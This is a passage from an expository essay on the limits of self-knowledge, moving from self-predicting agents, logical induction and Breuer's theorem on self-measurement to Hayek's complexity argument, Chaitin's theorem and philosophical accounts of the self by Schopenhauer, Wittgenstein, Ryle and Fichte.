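Catt and colleagues had conjectured that a condition ruling out such failures holds except in some exotic cases. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) disproved this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They showed that if an agent looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, then for some computable environment and some way of measuring simplicity, it never converges to the policy that is best according to its own beliefs.

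Meulemans and colleagues also introduced the reflective universal inductor, a single predictor of both an agent's actions and its observations, and proved that it exists. It averages over programs that each generate a whole history of actions and observations. These programs can consult an oracle that answers questions about the predictor itself, such as whether the probability it assigns to the next digit being 1 is above a certain threshold. As with reflective oracles, the answer may be random when the probability equals the threshold.

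The two constructions have different drawbacks. When a program never gives an answer, a reflective oracle may arbitrarily treat it as printing 0 or 1, which affects any average over programs. The inductor leaves the missing probability unassigned, but all agents that use it must start with the same prior beliefs, and each program must limit its number of queries before making any. This limit rules out exact planning over an endless future. Agents can still plan further ahead and more accurately over time, and Meulemans and colleagues show that such agents come close to the policy that is best according to their own beliefs.

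Because these agents predict themselves and the world together, their own actions can be evidence about what other agents will do. An agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can reason that if it cooperates, the copy probably will too. Game theorists usually treat the two choices as independent and conclude that both players should defect.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

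A program can also have consistent beliefs about itself without an oracle, if those beliefs only have to be accurate in the long run. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. The program is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Each strategy's trades must be a continuous function of the prices, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist each day.

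The inductor's probabilities are the output of a program, so it can assign probabilities to statements about them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if its probability for some statement is between 0.6 and 0.7 day after day, and not too close to either end, the inductor becomes almost certain that the probability is in that range. If the probability is clearly outside the range, the inductor becomes almost certain that it is outside. The margin needed at each end can shrink towards 0 over time, but the theorem doesn't cover probabilities within that margin.

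The contrarian case is the sentence "today's probability for this sentence is below 1/2". The inductor's probability for each day's version of this sentence approaches 1/2. Each day's probability is a definite number, so that day's sentence is either true or false, but its truth may depend on a tiny difference from 1/2. A strategy that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 1/2 could exploit that difference, but the rule about continuous trading excludes it.

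Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is computable, though the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The theorems also don't give a day by which its beliefs about itself will be accurate, so those beliefs may be badly wrong on any particular day.

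## Recording one's own complete physical state

When a system records its own present state, the record becomes part of that state and takes up room that could have held something else. This complicates a task that seems easier than prediction because the state already exists and the system only has to write it down.

Suppose a machine has eight on-off switches and uses three of them to record the state of all eight. By the counting argument, its 256 states must share eight records. If all 256 can occur, each record fits 32 of them, one for each combined setting of the other five switches, so the record doesn't rule out any of those settings.

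The record is informative only if some states of the machine are impossible. Suppose the machine copies switches 4, 5 and 6 into switches 1, 2 and 3. Right after copying, it can be in only 32 states. Each record fits four of them, because switches 7 and 8 can still be in any position. For the record to identify the whole state, each record must fit exactly one possible state, so the machine can have at most eight possible states at that moment.

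In some machines, switches 1 to 3 can record the complete state because switches 4 to 8 have rusted in the off position or always copy switches 1 to 3. The record is complete only because the other switches add no information. A machine that spends nearly all its time in seven states can come close to a complete record by giving each of those states its own record and using the eighth record for all other states.

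We could also avoid the shortage by counting all eight switches as the record. That gives 256 possible records for 256 states, and every record is correct. But in this sense every object, including a stone, records its own state. The machine also has no part left to read the record.

A machine can record its own complete state if it has enough blank memory. Suppose it has eight switches and its program guarantees that switches 5 to 8 start off, which leaves 16 possible starting states. If the machine copies switches 1 to 4 into switches 5 to 8, it holds a complete record of its state just before the copying. The record also determines the present state until switches 1 to 4 change, because the two halves match. After that, it describes only the past. Computers do something similar when they copy their working memory to an empty area of the disk before hibernating.

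### Breuer's theorem

Counting states is enough to rule out a complete self-record in a finite machine, but part of an infinite system can have as many states as the whole, as Dedekind's definition of an infinite set allows. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is finite or infinite.

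Here an observer is any part of the system whose state serves as a reading. For each reading x, let I(x) be the set of states of the whole that the observer infers to be possible from x. For each state s of the whole, let R(s) be the state of the observer when the whole is in state s. The theorem has two assumptions:

1. At least two different states of the whole, s and t, leave the observer in the same state, so that R(s) = R(t).
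2. The observer's inferences agree with its own reading. If s is in I(x), then R(s) = x.

The first assumption is that the observer is a proper part of the system and that something outside the observer can vary. The second rules out an observer whose dial reads 5 but who concludes that the whole system is in a state where the dial reads 6.

To distinguish s from t, the observer needs a reading x that fits s but not t, and a reading y that fits t but not s. By the second assumption, x = R(s) and y = R(t). But R(s) = R(t), so x and y are the same reading, which would have to both fit and not fit s. The observer therefore can't distinguish s from t.

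The proof holds even when the observer has as many possible states as the whole system, a case that counting can't rule out. Suppose the system's state is a pair of whole numbers (x, y), and the observer is the part that holds x. There are as many whole numbers as pairs of them, so x could serve as a code for a pair. The code from Scott's space of sets, for example, gives (0, 4) the number 14. But when the observer holds 14, the system is in some state (14, y), not (0, 4). With that code, only the readings 0 and 1 can be right about the present state, and only when y is 0. Other codes may do better, but each value of x can be right about at most one value of y.

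The proof doesn't depend on how the observer arrived at its reading, so it holds whether the underlying laws are deterministic or random. It applies to classical and quantum systems because both have a suitable R. For a classical system, R drops the positions and velocities of everything outside the observer. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the result by the obvious fact that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. For a quantum system, R gives the observer's reduced state, which fixes the probabilities for every measurement on the observer alone.

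The theorem covers only descriptions of the observer's present state. The observer's reading may have been different at an earlier time, so the second assumption doesn't apply to descriptions of past states. The theorem also sets no limit on how much an observer can record. If seven of the eight switches form the observer, it can distinguish any two states except those that differ only in the eighth switch.

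### Correlations between the observer and the outside

In quantum mechanics, two systems can have a joint state that the states of the separate systems don't determine. Suppose the observer's record is a qubit, a quantum system that gives 0 or 1 when someone measures it, and the outside system is another qubit. Two of their possible joint states are

plus state: (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

minus state: (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2.

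In both states, any measurement on the observer's qubit alone gives each of its two results half the time. R is therefore the same for both, so the observer can't distinguish them. An outsider with access to both qubits can distinguish them by making another measurement on each, with results + and −. The two results always agree in the plus state and always disagree in the minus state. Physicists call these EPR correlations, after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. As a corollary of his theorem, Breuer concludes that an observer can't measure the EPR correlations between itself and an outside system.

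The observer also can't distinguish the plus state from an ordinary mixture, in which the pair is in state 00 half the time and state 11 the other half. This bears on whether an observer could notice that a measurement had left it in a superposition. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* objects that in any single case from the mixture, the observer's state is definitely 0 or definitely 1, whereas its reduced state in the plus state is neither. The theorem's first assumption then fails for this pair of states, and the paper concludes that the observer can distinguish them from inside.

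The theorem proves that the observer can't distinguish two states that leave the observer in the same state, but it doesn't follow that the observer can distinguish all the others. For example, a qubit that is definitely 0 and a qubit with even chances of 0 and 1 can both give the result 0, and no single measurement on the qubit can distinguish the two cases with certainty.

### Albert's automaton

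In *On Quantum-mechanical Automata* (1983), the philosopher of physics David Albert described a machine that seems to know more about itself than any outsider can. The machine measures whether a particle's spin is up or down and stores the result in a register. If quantum mechanics applies to the machine as it does to everything else, and measurement doesn't collapse the state, the particle and the register end up in the joint state

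(|up, "up"⟩ + |down, "down"⟩)/√2.

Let A be a measurement that tests whether they are in exactly this joint state. The result is certain to be yes, so a physicist can perform A without disturbing anything. The physicist then tells the machine the result, and the machine stores it in a second register.

The machine can now correctly predict the result of the next measurement, whether someone performs A again or measures the spin. Performing A again will give yes, and measuring the spin will give a result that matches the first register.

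No outsider can be in this position, because A and the spin are incompatible. If an outsider measures the spin, the joint state is destroyed, and a measurement of A then gives yes only half the time. The machine can't get around this by announcing the spin, because the announcement also destroys the joint state.

Albert's machine is consistent with Breuer's theorem. The observable A concerns only the particle and the first register, and the machine stores the result in the second register, which is outside both. The machine therefore has no record of a state that includes the record itself.

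In *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998), the philosopher Bradley Monton accepted that we can predict and measure the values of two incompatible observables in this way, but denied that we can know both values simultaneously. The usual rule that an observable has a value only if the quantum state makes one result certain supports him. The joint state makes the result of A certain, but not the spin or the contents of the first register. The spin therefore has no value for the machine to know, and the register contains no definite belief about it. The prediction that the spin and the register will match is still safe, because they match in both parts of the superposition. Monton's conclusion would need a different argument under interpretations that give the register a definite result anyway.

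### Diagonal arguments about measurement

Svozil adapts Cantor's diagonal argument to argue against complete self-inspection. The rows and columns of his table are measurements, and the entries are results. A disturbance changes every result into a different one. The diagonal changed in this way matches no row of the table, so at least one self-inspection is impossible.

The argument depends on the premise that measuring a property always changes it. Robson (2024), in *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality*, gives the everyday example of a thermometer that takes heat from the pan of water it measures, so a large thermometer in a small pan reads below the original temperature. Svozil grants that in classical physics we can make the disturbance as small as we like, for instance by coupling a very light measuring pendulum to a very heavy one. He argues that we can't do this in quantum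 mechanics, because the two systems must exchange at least one quantum.

But a disturbance of the system need not change the result. If a thermometer cools the water by a thousandth of a degree, the reading to the nearest degree usually stays the same. Some quantum measurements leave the measured property unchanged, as A does in Albert's example. If the disturbance leaves even one result unchanged, the flip has a fixed point and the contradiction may disappear. Breuer's theorem doesn't have this weakness, since it would hold even if measurement disturbed nothing.

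Aerts, in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (2005), used a diagonal argument about reliability instead. He calls an observer perfect for a property if its answer is right whatever state the observed system is in. Without this condition, a dial stuck on "yes" would count as perfect whenever the answer was yes. Aerts argues that an observer that is perfect for one of its own properties can't also be perfect for the question of whether it is perfect. If the observer correctly answers no, it has made a perfect observation, so the answer should have been yes.

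This step seems to confuse an observer's judgment of its own temperature with its judgment of its own reliability. An observer that correctly denies being a perfect judge of its temperature is right about its reliability, but it still isn't a perfect judge of its temperature. Aerts points out that a second observer could check the first, although the second observer's reliability would then be in question.

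Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, extends the diagonal method to measurements on any system. He lists the programs that compute measurement results, with one column for each state of the system, and flips the results on the diagonal to get a measurement that no program computes. He takes this to explain why new information about a system is always available, as it is in quantum mechanics. But he assumes that every set of states corresponds to a measurable property. With infinitely many states, there are more sets of states than programs, so some sets must lack a program. We could equally conclude that some sets don't correspond to any possible measurement.

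### Observing one's own machinery

Fields and colleagues consider a finite system that exchanges information with its surroundings across a boundary of N bits. To get a meaningful measurement from some of these bits, the system needs internal machinery that supplies a standard of comparison, as a metre stick does for length. They call this machinery a quantum reference frame. They prove that a system can't use a reference frame to determine the size of the frame's machinery, the number of boundary bits the frame reads, or its output for every input. The system also can't use the frame to determine these facts about any other frame, and one component of a system can't determine them about another component.

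The proof relies on counting. Except in trivial cases, a frame that reads m bits needs machinery of more than m bits, so it cannot read enough bits to count its own parts. But recording the number of parts takes far fewer bits than there are parts. A machine with 1,000 switches can store the number 1,000 in ten of them, and, as we saw, a short program can print its own length. The proof therefore works only if the system has to learn its size by observing its parts.

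Fields and colleagues write that their theorem allows systems to have models of themselves, but rules out building such models from observation alone or testing them by observation. They also derive the classical version from a 1956 theorem by Edward Moore, which shows that no finite series of tests on a sealed box can establish what function it computes. Suppose a lamp on the box lights each time we press a button. After 1,000 presses, we still can't rule out that the box was built so that the lamp stops lighting at press 1,001. Prior knowledge of the design could rule this out. For example, if we knew that the box was deterministic and had fewer than 1,000 internal states, we would know that it was already repeating itself.

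Adding a supervising component doesn't help, because the supervisor has the same limits as the parts it supervises. One example is a neural network with a switch that turns training on and off. Each connection uses its own weight, but no component has access to all the weights, the architecture or the function that the network computes. This is true of ordinary networks, but engineers can wire a network differently. The network that Chang and Lipson trained to output its own weights had approximate access to many of them.

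Fields and colleagues also conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", which goes further than the theorem. A computer with a working temperature sensor on its processor has very incomplete information about itself, but the temperature it records is a real measurement.

### The dispute over relational quantum mechanics

In relational quantum mechanics, which Carlo Rovelli introduced in 1996, facts about a system hold only relative to other systems that interact with it, and any physical interaction counts as a measurement. Suppose a system F measures a system S. S then has a definite value relative to F, but F and S are in a joint superposition relative to an outside system W that hasn't interacted with them. According to Rovelli, F can't adopt W's description, which includes F, because F can't fully describe itself and correlations between a system and itself have no meaning.

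Muciño, Okon and Sudarsky reject this use of Breuer's theorem in *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021). They agree that the state of an apparatus can't encode the state of a whole that includes it. But this limits what the apparatus can reveal, and they see no reason why it should change how the system physically evolves. Robson notes the dispute and, instead of relying on the theorems, makes it an axiom of the interpretation that a system can't measure itself and so can't assign itself a quantum state.

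The axiom is much stronger than Breuer's theorem, which implies only that there are some states of the whole that the observer cannot tell apart. The eight-switch machine can correctly record three of its other switches. A defender of the axiom could reply that one part of the machine is then measuring another part rather than itself, but this makes the axiom a rule about what "measuring itself" means, which the theorem does not support.

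Di Biagio and Rovelli make a similar argument about a different theorem, by Časlav Brukner, in *Relational Quantum Mechanics is about Facts, not States* (2021). They accept Brukner's mathematics but argue that the theorem restricts what "knowledge" can mean in quantum mechanics. In their interpretation, facts occur relative to any physical system, and the system doesn't have to know them in the ordinary sense.

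### Snapshots of a running network

Engineers often need a running network of computers to save its own state, for example so that it can restart after a failure. The computers have no shared clock accurate enough to record their states at the same instant, and some messages are always in transit. In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport gave a method for saving the network's state without stopping it.

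Their method assumes that every message arrives and that messages on the same connection arrive in order. One computer records its own state and immediately sends a marker along each outgoing connection. Any other computer does the same when it first receives a marker. After recording its state, each computer also records the messages that reach it on each connection before that connection's marker does, because these messages were in transit.

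Suppose two bank branches, A and B, hold £100 each.

1. A records £100 and sends a marker to B. It then sends B £30, which leaves A with £70.
2. Before the marker arrives, B sends A £20, which leaves B with £80.
3. The marker reaches B ahead of the £30. B records £80 and sends a marker to A, behind the £20.
4. The £20 reaches A before B's marker, so A records it as money in transit.

The snapshot shows £100 at A, £80 at B and £20 in transit, which add up to the correct total of £200. The bank was never in this state, because A had only £70 by the time B had £80, but it could have been if B had sent its money first. Without the marker, B might have recorded its balance after receiving the £30. The snapshot would then have counted that money at both branches, for a total of £230.

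Chandy and Lamport proved that the network could always have reached the recorded state from its state when the snapshot began, and could have gone on from there to its state when the snapshot ended. The snapshot can therefore be used to reliably detect conditions that never go away once they arise. One such condition is deadlock, in which every computer in a group is waiting for another one in the group. If the snapshot contains a deadlock, the network is still deadlocked when the snapshot ends.

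The method records a state that the system could have passed through, which need not match the whole system at any one instant. The counting argument still applies, because the snapshot covers the balances and the messages but not the extra memory where the computers store the snapshot.

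## Whether a mind must be more complex than what it explains

The counting argument shows a limit on what a system can record about itself, but an explanation usually requires less than a full record. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that explanation has a similar limit. He regarded explaining as a kind of classifying, and claimed that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than those objects. He concluded that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

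### Hayek's argument

In Hayek's theory, an impulse from the eye or ear sets off further impulses in the brain, and two stimuli seem alike if they set off the same ones. Perceiving something therefore means classifying it. An explanation classifies several things jointly. The brain builds a model from classes it already has, and the model shows what will follow when those things occur together.

He measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and an apparatus's complexity by the number of classes it can respond to differently. Suppose a machine sorts fruit by whether it is ripe, whether it is bruised and whether it is large. Each piece of fruit gets three answers, but there are 2³ = 8 combinations of answers, and the machine needs a different response to each. With m such yes-or-no features it needs 2ᵐ responses, and with m attributes that each have n possible values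 it needs nᵐ. For five attributes with ten values each, every object falls into five classes, while the apparatus has to distinguish 100,000.

Hayek then treated schemes of classification as things to be classified too. A machine that accepts or rejects each of the eight kinds of fruit can do so in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so an apparatus that had to tell all these schemes apart would need 256 different responses. By the same reasoning, he thought, only a brain of a higher order could explain ours in detail, and that brain couldn't explain itself either.

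Hayek did think we could explain the *principle* on which the brain works. This kind of explanation covers what a class of things has in common and leaves out the details of each. Most people who understand clockwork know how it can turn a pair of hands at constant speeds, but they couldn't say where the hands of a particular clock will be at a given moment. Likewise, we may know exactly how waves form without being able to predict the next wave at some spot in the ocean. Oliva (2015), in *The Road to Servomechanisms*, shows that Hayek used negative feedback, in which a system corrects its own errors, to explain in principle how purposive behaviour arises.

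Hayek first published the argument in 1943, as Lewis recounts in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, to oppose people who wanted to replace all talk of beliefs and purposes with physical descriptions. If the brain can't produce a complete physical account of itself, social scientists have to keep using mental terms. Cheung (2011) reports in *Beyond Complexity* that commentators commonly think the argument also strengthened Hayek's case against "constructivist rationalism", his name for excessive faith in designing society by reason.

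### Features and combinations

Hayek's argument makes the fruit machine look more complex than the fruit only because it compares the features of one piece of fruit with the machine's possible responses to every piece. Suppose the machine has three detectors, each with its own lamp. The lamps can form eight patterns, one for each of the eight kinds of fruit that three features allow. The fruit and the machine are then equal whether we count features (three) or combinations (eight). The argument does show that a classifier needs at least as many responses as there are kinds to distinguish, but it doesn't show that the classifier needs more.

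One of his illustrations has a similar problem. He claims that no calculating machine can work out how many different operations it can perform, because that number is far higher than the highest number it can show. If the machine can show numbers up to 999,999,999, there are 500,000,000 ways to reach that total by adding two different numbers, 499,999,999 ways to reach the total one lower, and so on. The number of all such additions is 500,000,000², or 25 followed by sixteen zeros, which the machine can show in two halves of nine digits each. Multiplication, division and longer sums make the full count larger, but the machine can show a longer number in more parts if there is somewhere to write them down.

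### Hayek on Cantor and Gödel

In a 1962 paper, *Rules, Perception and Intelligibility* (published in Spanish as *Reglas, percepción e inteligibilidad*, 2018), Hayek wrote that his conclusion seemed to follow from Cantor's theorem. As he understood the theorem, any system of classification has more classes than things to classify, which presumably means that no system of classes can contain itself. He added that he didn't feel competent to attempt a proof.

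The first part is right if we count every possible class. Three things form eight classes, including the empty one, just as three features gave eight kinds of fruit. The second part doesn't follow, because a system of classification doesn't have to include every possible class, and a library can list its catalogue among its own books. Some schemes lack a description, but as with Lawvere's theorem, that doesn't show that the brain's own scheme is one of them.

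The 1962 paper also contains a regress argument. Hayek held that others can understand what we say only because the same rules guide their minds and ours. He inferred that we can't communicate these rules, and that conscious thought must depend on rules that are not conscious. He allowed that a mind might learn to state a rule it previously couldn't, but thought it would then rely on new and more complex rules.

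Hayek is right that a system must apply some rules without first consulting a statement of them, or it would never start. But the system may still be able to state those rules. For example, programmers have written compilers for the language C in C. A compiler turns a program's text into machine instructions, so these compilers state in C the rules that give C programs their effect. The computer running the compiler also applies rules built into its processor, and a C program can describe those too.

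Hayek also suggested that Gödel's theorem is a special case of his own principle that conscious thought is always guided by rules we can't state. This seems mistaken, since the rules of the systems Gödel studied can all be stated within those systems. Van Den Hauwe (2011), in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism*, concludes that the two ideas are related by analogy or metaphor. He also calls it "highly questionable" to read Hayek's theory as showing that the mind is not a machine. *The Sensory Order* supports him on this point, since Hayek saw no contradiction in people building a machine that reproduces the brain's action and predicts what the brain will do, much as they build calculators to solve problems they haven't solved themselves.

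### Storing, simulating, compressing and understanding

Hayek's premise is closest to being true for storage, because by the counting argument a memory needs at least as many states as there are things it must distinguish.

A system can simulate something larger than itself if it has somewhere else to write. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin published a universal Turing machine with 22 instructions. Given enough tape, it can run any program, including a coded version of itself or a program with millions of instructions. The tape has to hold the whole program and its working, so the machine and tape together are larger than what they simulate, but the machine alone isn't. A person with enough paper and a full description of a brain could simulate it in the same way, but at one neuron per second, updating each of the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons once would take about 2,700 years.

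A compressed description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. We can recover the state of a deterministic program that takes no input by rerunning it. After a trillion steps, that state may fill billions of bits, but describing it takes only the program's text, 40 bits for the number of steps, and a few fixed instructions. Reconstructing the state takes a trillion steps and enough memory to hold it.

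Most strings have no such short description. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can be shortened by more than ten bits. A brain also receives input throughout its life, so much of its present state may depend on accidents of experience that no short program would reproduce.

Kolmogorov complexity gives us a version of Hayek's premise that is true. If a program e prints an exact description x without further input, then

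K(x) ≤ K(e) + c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The explainer must therefore be about as complex as what it describes, or more so. But it need not be strictly more complex, and nothing prevents x from being the text of e. For a quine, the inequality says only that K(e) ≤ K(e) + c.

Understanding, at least when it means explaining a principle, doesn't require an exact description. Hayek himself observed that simpler models generally apply to more things. Someone may understand how nerve cells pass on signals without being able to list the cells in any brain. The person simulating a brain on paper might also follow every instruction without understanding its purpose.

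Several people can also share a detailed explanation. No single engineer could list the billions of transistors in a modern processor, but a team with good records can answer questions about any of them. Hayek had a reason to doubt that people could divide up the mind this way. In his theory, each mental process gets its character from its relations to all the others, so nobody could fully explain one without explaining the whole. The parts of a processor also depend on one another, but engineers can work on one part if they know what signals it receives and sends. Hayek's count of classes doesn't show whether the brain divides up as conveniently, which is a question for neuroscience. He could reply that the team and its records are a more complex apparatus than one brain. They are, but then people working together can explain a human brain in detail, even if the team can't explain itself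 equally well.

### Chaitin's theorem

We can prove that a string is simple by exhibiting a short program that prints it, but proving that no short program exists is much harder. In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that for every sound formal system F with enough arithmetic to express such claims, there is a number L such that F can't prove K(s) > L for any particular string s, where K(s) is the length of the shortest program that prints s.

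The proof uses a program that, for a chosen number N, goes through the proofs in F one by one until it finds one showing that K(s) > N for some string s. The program then prints s and stops.

Suppose the rules of F and the instructions for searching take 10,000 bits. Writing N into the program takes only about log₂ N more, so if N is a million, the program has 10,020 bits. If it found a proof, it would print a string that, according to F, needs a program of more than a million bits. But the 10,020-bit program would have printed that string, so F would have proved something false. Since F is sound, the search never succeeds. With these figures, the same reasoning works for any N of 10,014 or more.

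An article in Scientific American relates Gödel's proof to two paradoxes, "This statement is false" and "This statement is unprovable". Chaitin's proof is closer to a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to the librarian G. G. Berry, about "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables". That phrase appears to name the integer in eighteen syllables.

Strings above the bound are easy to find. If we toss a coin 20,000 times and write down the results, the string almost certainly has a complexity far above 10,014. But F can't prove that this string, or any other specific string, has a complexity above 10,014.

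Chaitin's theorem limits proofs that a string's complexity is *high*. Proving that a thing is complex is different from describing or explaining it, so the theorem doesn't confirm Hayek's claim, though it may seem to. Chaitin himself later said that ten pounds of axioms can't yield a twenty-pound theorem, but this isn't literally true. From the short axiom that everything equals itself, we can derive "s = s" for any string s, however long and random. A system can also contain its own full text, work out its length and prove that its complexity is at most that length plus a constant. If the text is long enough, the system can't prove that no much shorter text would do, so it would have a complete description of its program without knowing whether it was the most concise one.

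### Complex predictors

Prediction is closer to what Hayek had in mind. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg considered programs that read the first digits of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Legg asked how complex a predictor must be to learn every computable sequence of complexity at most n.

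He used a contrarian sequence. For any predictor p, let each digit be the opposite of the one p predicts from the digits before it. The predictor is wrong every time. To generate this sequence, we need only the text of p and a short instruction to reverse its predictions, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence can't be among them, and therefore

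K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n. This is close to Hayek's premise, but differs in three ways. The predictor may be slightly simpler than some of the sequences it learns. It also doesn't need to be much more complex than n, since Legg showed that about n + log n bits are enough. And the bound applies only to predictors that must learn *every* sequence up to that level. For example, a million random digits followed by endless 0s form a very complex sequence, but a simple program that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes after the first million digits.

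The bound therefore doesn't apply to a system that has to predict only itself. A simple rule may be enough for such a system, as Lloyd could have used one to predict his lunch order.

Legg then used Chaitin's method to show that highly capable predictors exist but that we can't prove how capable they are. Suppose a sound formal system could prove, for some very large n, that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could search for the first such proof and print the predictor. The predictor's complexity would be little more than the length of the search program, which grows only with log n. But a predictor that capable must itself have complexity of nearly n, so once n is large enough, the system can't contain such a proof.

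## Whether the knowing subject can be an object to itself

The limits so far come from how much a system can store, compute or prove. Some philosophers have instead argued that a mind can't fully know itself because whatever does the knowing can't also be the thing it knows. Arthur Schopenhauer wrote in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), "That which knows all things and is known by none is the subject."

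Schopenhauer counted even our own bodies among the objects we know. When a person looks at their hands, the subject is whatever the hands appear to. Every object presupposes a subject in this sense, so he thought that nobody could find the subject among the objects. *Self Knowledge and Self Reference* (Howell, 2006) quotes David Hume's earlier report that when he looked for his self, he only ever found particular perceptions, such as heat, pain or hatred. Hume was describing his own search, whereas Schopenhauer claimed that every such search must fail.

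### The eye and the field of sight

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the claim its best-known image in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922). He imagines writing a book called "The World as I Found It", which would describe his body and report which parts of it obey his will, but couldn't mention the subject who found all this. He concludes that the subject is a limit of the world and not a part of it. He compares the subject to the eye, which doesn't see itself, and adds that nothing in the visual field lets us infer that an eye sees it.

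This is doubtful as a claim about real eyes. We can see our eyes in a mirror, and we can infer from blurred vision that we need glasses. But in both cases we learn about the eye as one more object, which an optician can examine. Wittgenstein says that the subject he means is neither the human body nor the soul that psychology studies. *A Significant 'False Perception' of Wittgenstein's Draft on Mind's Eye* (2014) argues that the drawing printed with the passage has misled readers. Scholars have taken it to show an eye inside its own field of sight, but Wittgenstein's drafts show the usual way of drawing the field, which he was criticising.

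Wittgenstein borrowed Schopenhauer's words, but Pears finds it hard to say how far this commits Wittgenstein to Schopenhauer's ideas. A few lines later, Wittgenstein writes that the self shrinks to a point without extension and that only the world remains. This doesn't seem to describe a hidden thing with a nature of its own.

The argument that these writers share runs roughly as follows:

1. To know something is to have it as an object, distinct from the act of knowing it.
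2. No act of knowing is distinct from itself.
3. So no act of knowing is its own object.
4. The subject, as knower, is present only in its current act of knowing.
5. So the subject, as knower, can never be an object to itself.

Even if we accept the first four steps, they don't justify the "never" in the fifth. They imply only that an act of knowing can't be its own object, which leaves open whether a later act can have it as an object.

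### One act behind

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle discussed what he called the "systematic elusiveness" of the "I". He defined a higher-order action as one that we can't describe without mentioning another action. For example, blackmailing a deserter is of a higher order than deserting, because the blackmail is about the desertion. Children learn to tease, question and criticise other people, and later do the same to themselves. Ryle thought that self-consciousness consists of such acts, and that they are as open to bias and carelessness as our judgments of others.

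Ryle held that a higher-order act can't be about itself. A diarist who tries to record everything they do must also record writing the diary. Each new entry can report the writing of the previous one, so after 100 entries the diary covers the writing of the first 99. The next entry can report the writing of the hundredth.

The diarist therefore always has some act left to record, but can record any particular act later. Similarly, someone is always the youngest person alive, but nobody stays the youngest. Schopenhauer's conclusion requires a single thing that escapes every act of knowing, but the argument shows only that a different thing escapes each act. When a diarist dies, their last act goes unrecorded in the diary, but other people can describe it.

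Ryle's other example is a singing-master who mimics, with exaggeration, each word his pupil sings, and then tries to do the same with his own singing. He has to mimic his mimicry too, so he never gets past the first word. He is always only one sound behind, whereas the machine that simulated itself from the beginning fell further behind with every step.

Ryle concluded that the "elusive residuum" is no ultimate mystery. He used it to explain why people feel that they could describe last year's self completely but never today's, and why our own next act seems unpredictable to us. When we predict what we will do, we can't take that very prediction into account, even though making it may change what we do. He added that other people may still be able to predict the act, and that we may be able to explain it afterwards. As with MacKay's brain scientist, the omission matters only if the prediction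 changes the act.

Some acts can be about themselves, although Ryle was right that a word can't be an exaggerated version of itself. A diarist can write, "I wrote this entry at nine o'clock", and the earlier Python program correctly printed its own length. So step 3 is false if an act's "object" is just whatever the act describes. Step 3 may be true of an inspection that has to wait until its object is complete, because that inspection must lag behind its object.

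### Explaining self-awareness by reflection

Ryle's diarist already knows whose acts the diary is about. In the 1790s, the German philosopher J. G. Fichte asked how anyone becomes aware of themselves in the first place. The usual answer was that a subject becomes self-aware by turning its attention back on itself. In a 1966 essay, *Fichte's Original Insight*, Dieter Henrich called this the reflection theory and credited Fichte with discovering that it can't work.

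Dews (2025), in *Commemorating Dieter Henrich*, sets out two objections. The first is that reflection is supposed to produce the self-aware subject, but if it finds that subject, the subject must already have existed. The second concerns recognition. A customer who glances at a shop's security monitor may realise that they are the person on the screen by recognising the hairstyle or clothes, but only if they already know that they themselves have that hairstyle or those clothes.

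In *Fichte's Original Insight Reviewed*, Sá Pereira (2021) presents the second objection as a dilemma. To know that I am the object of my reflection, I must know that I am the one reflecting. If I learn this from a further act of reflection, the same question arises about that act, and so on without end. If I know it without further reflection, I was already aware of myself, and the theory assumes what it is meant to explain.

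This regress differs from the regress of maps, which requires the finished map to have infinitely many parts. Here, each recognition depends on an earlier one, so nobody could ever make the first. The regress rules out only the theory that *all* self-awareness comes from recognising an object as oneself. People can still recognise themselves on monitors, provided they have some self-awareness of another kind.

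Fichte tried three descriptions of this other kind. He first wrote that the I "posits itself absolutely", meaning that it comes into being through its own act. Henrich objected that an act can create something without including any knowledge of the act. Ulrich Pothast, a member of Henrich's circle, asked how a self that doesn't yet exist could perform any act at all. Fichte's second formula, that the I posits itself *as* positing itself, adds the knowledge but doesn't explain how it relates to the act. The third describes the I as an activity with an eye implanted in it. This makes seeing part of the activity, whereas Wittgenstein's eye lies outside what it sees. But the implanted eye is a metaphor and not an explanation. *From Being Reflexive to Absolute Reflection* (Schick 2021) defends Fichte against Henrich by interpreting the absolute I as a modified form of the reflection theory.

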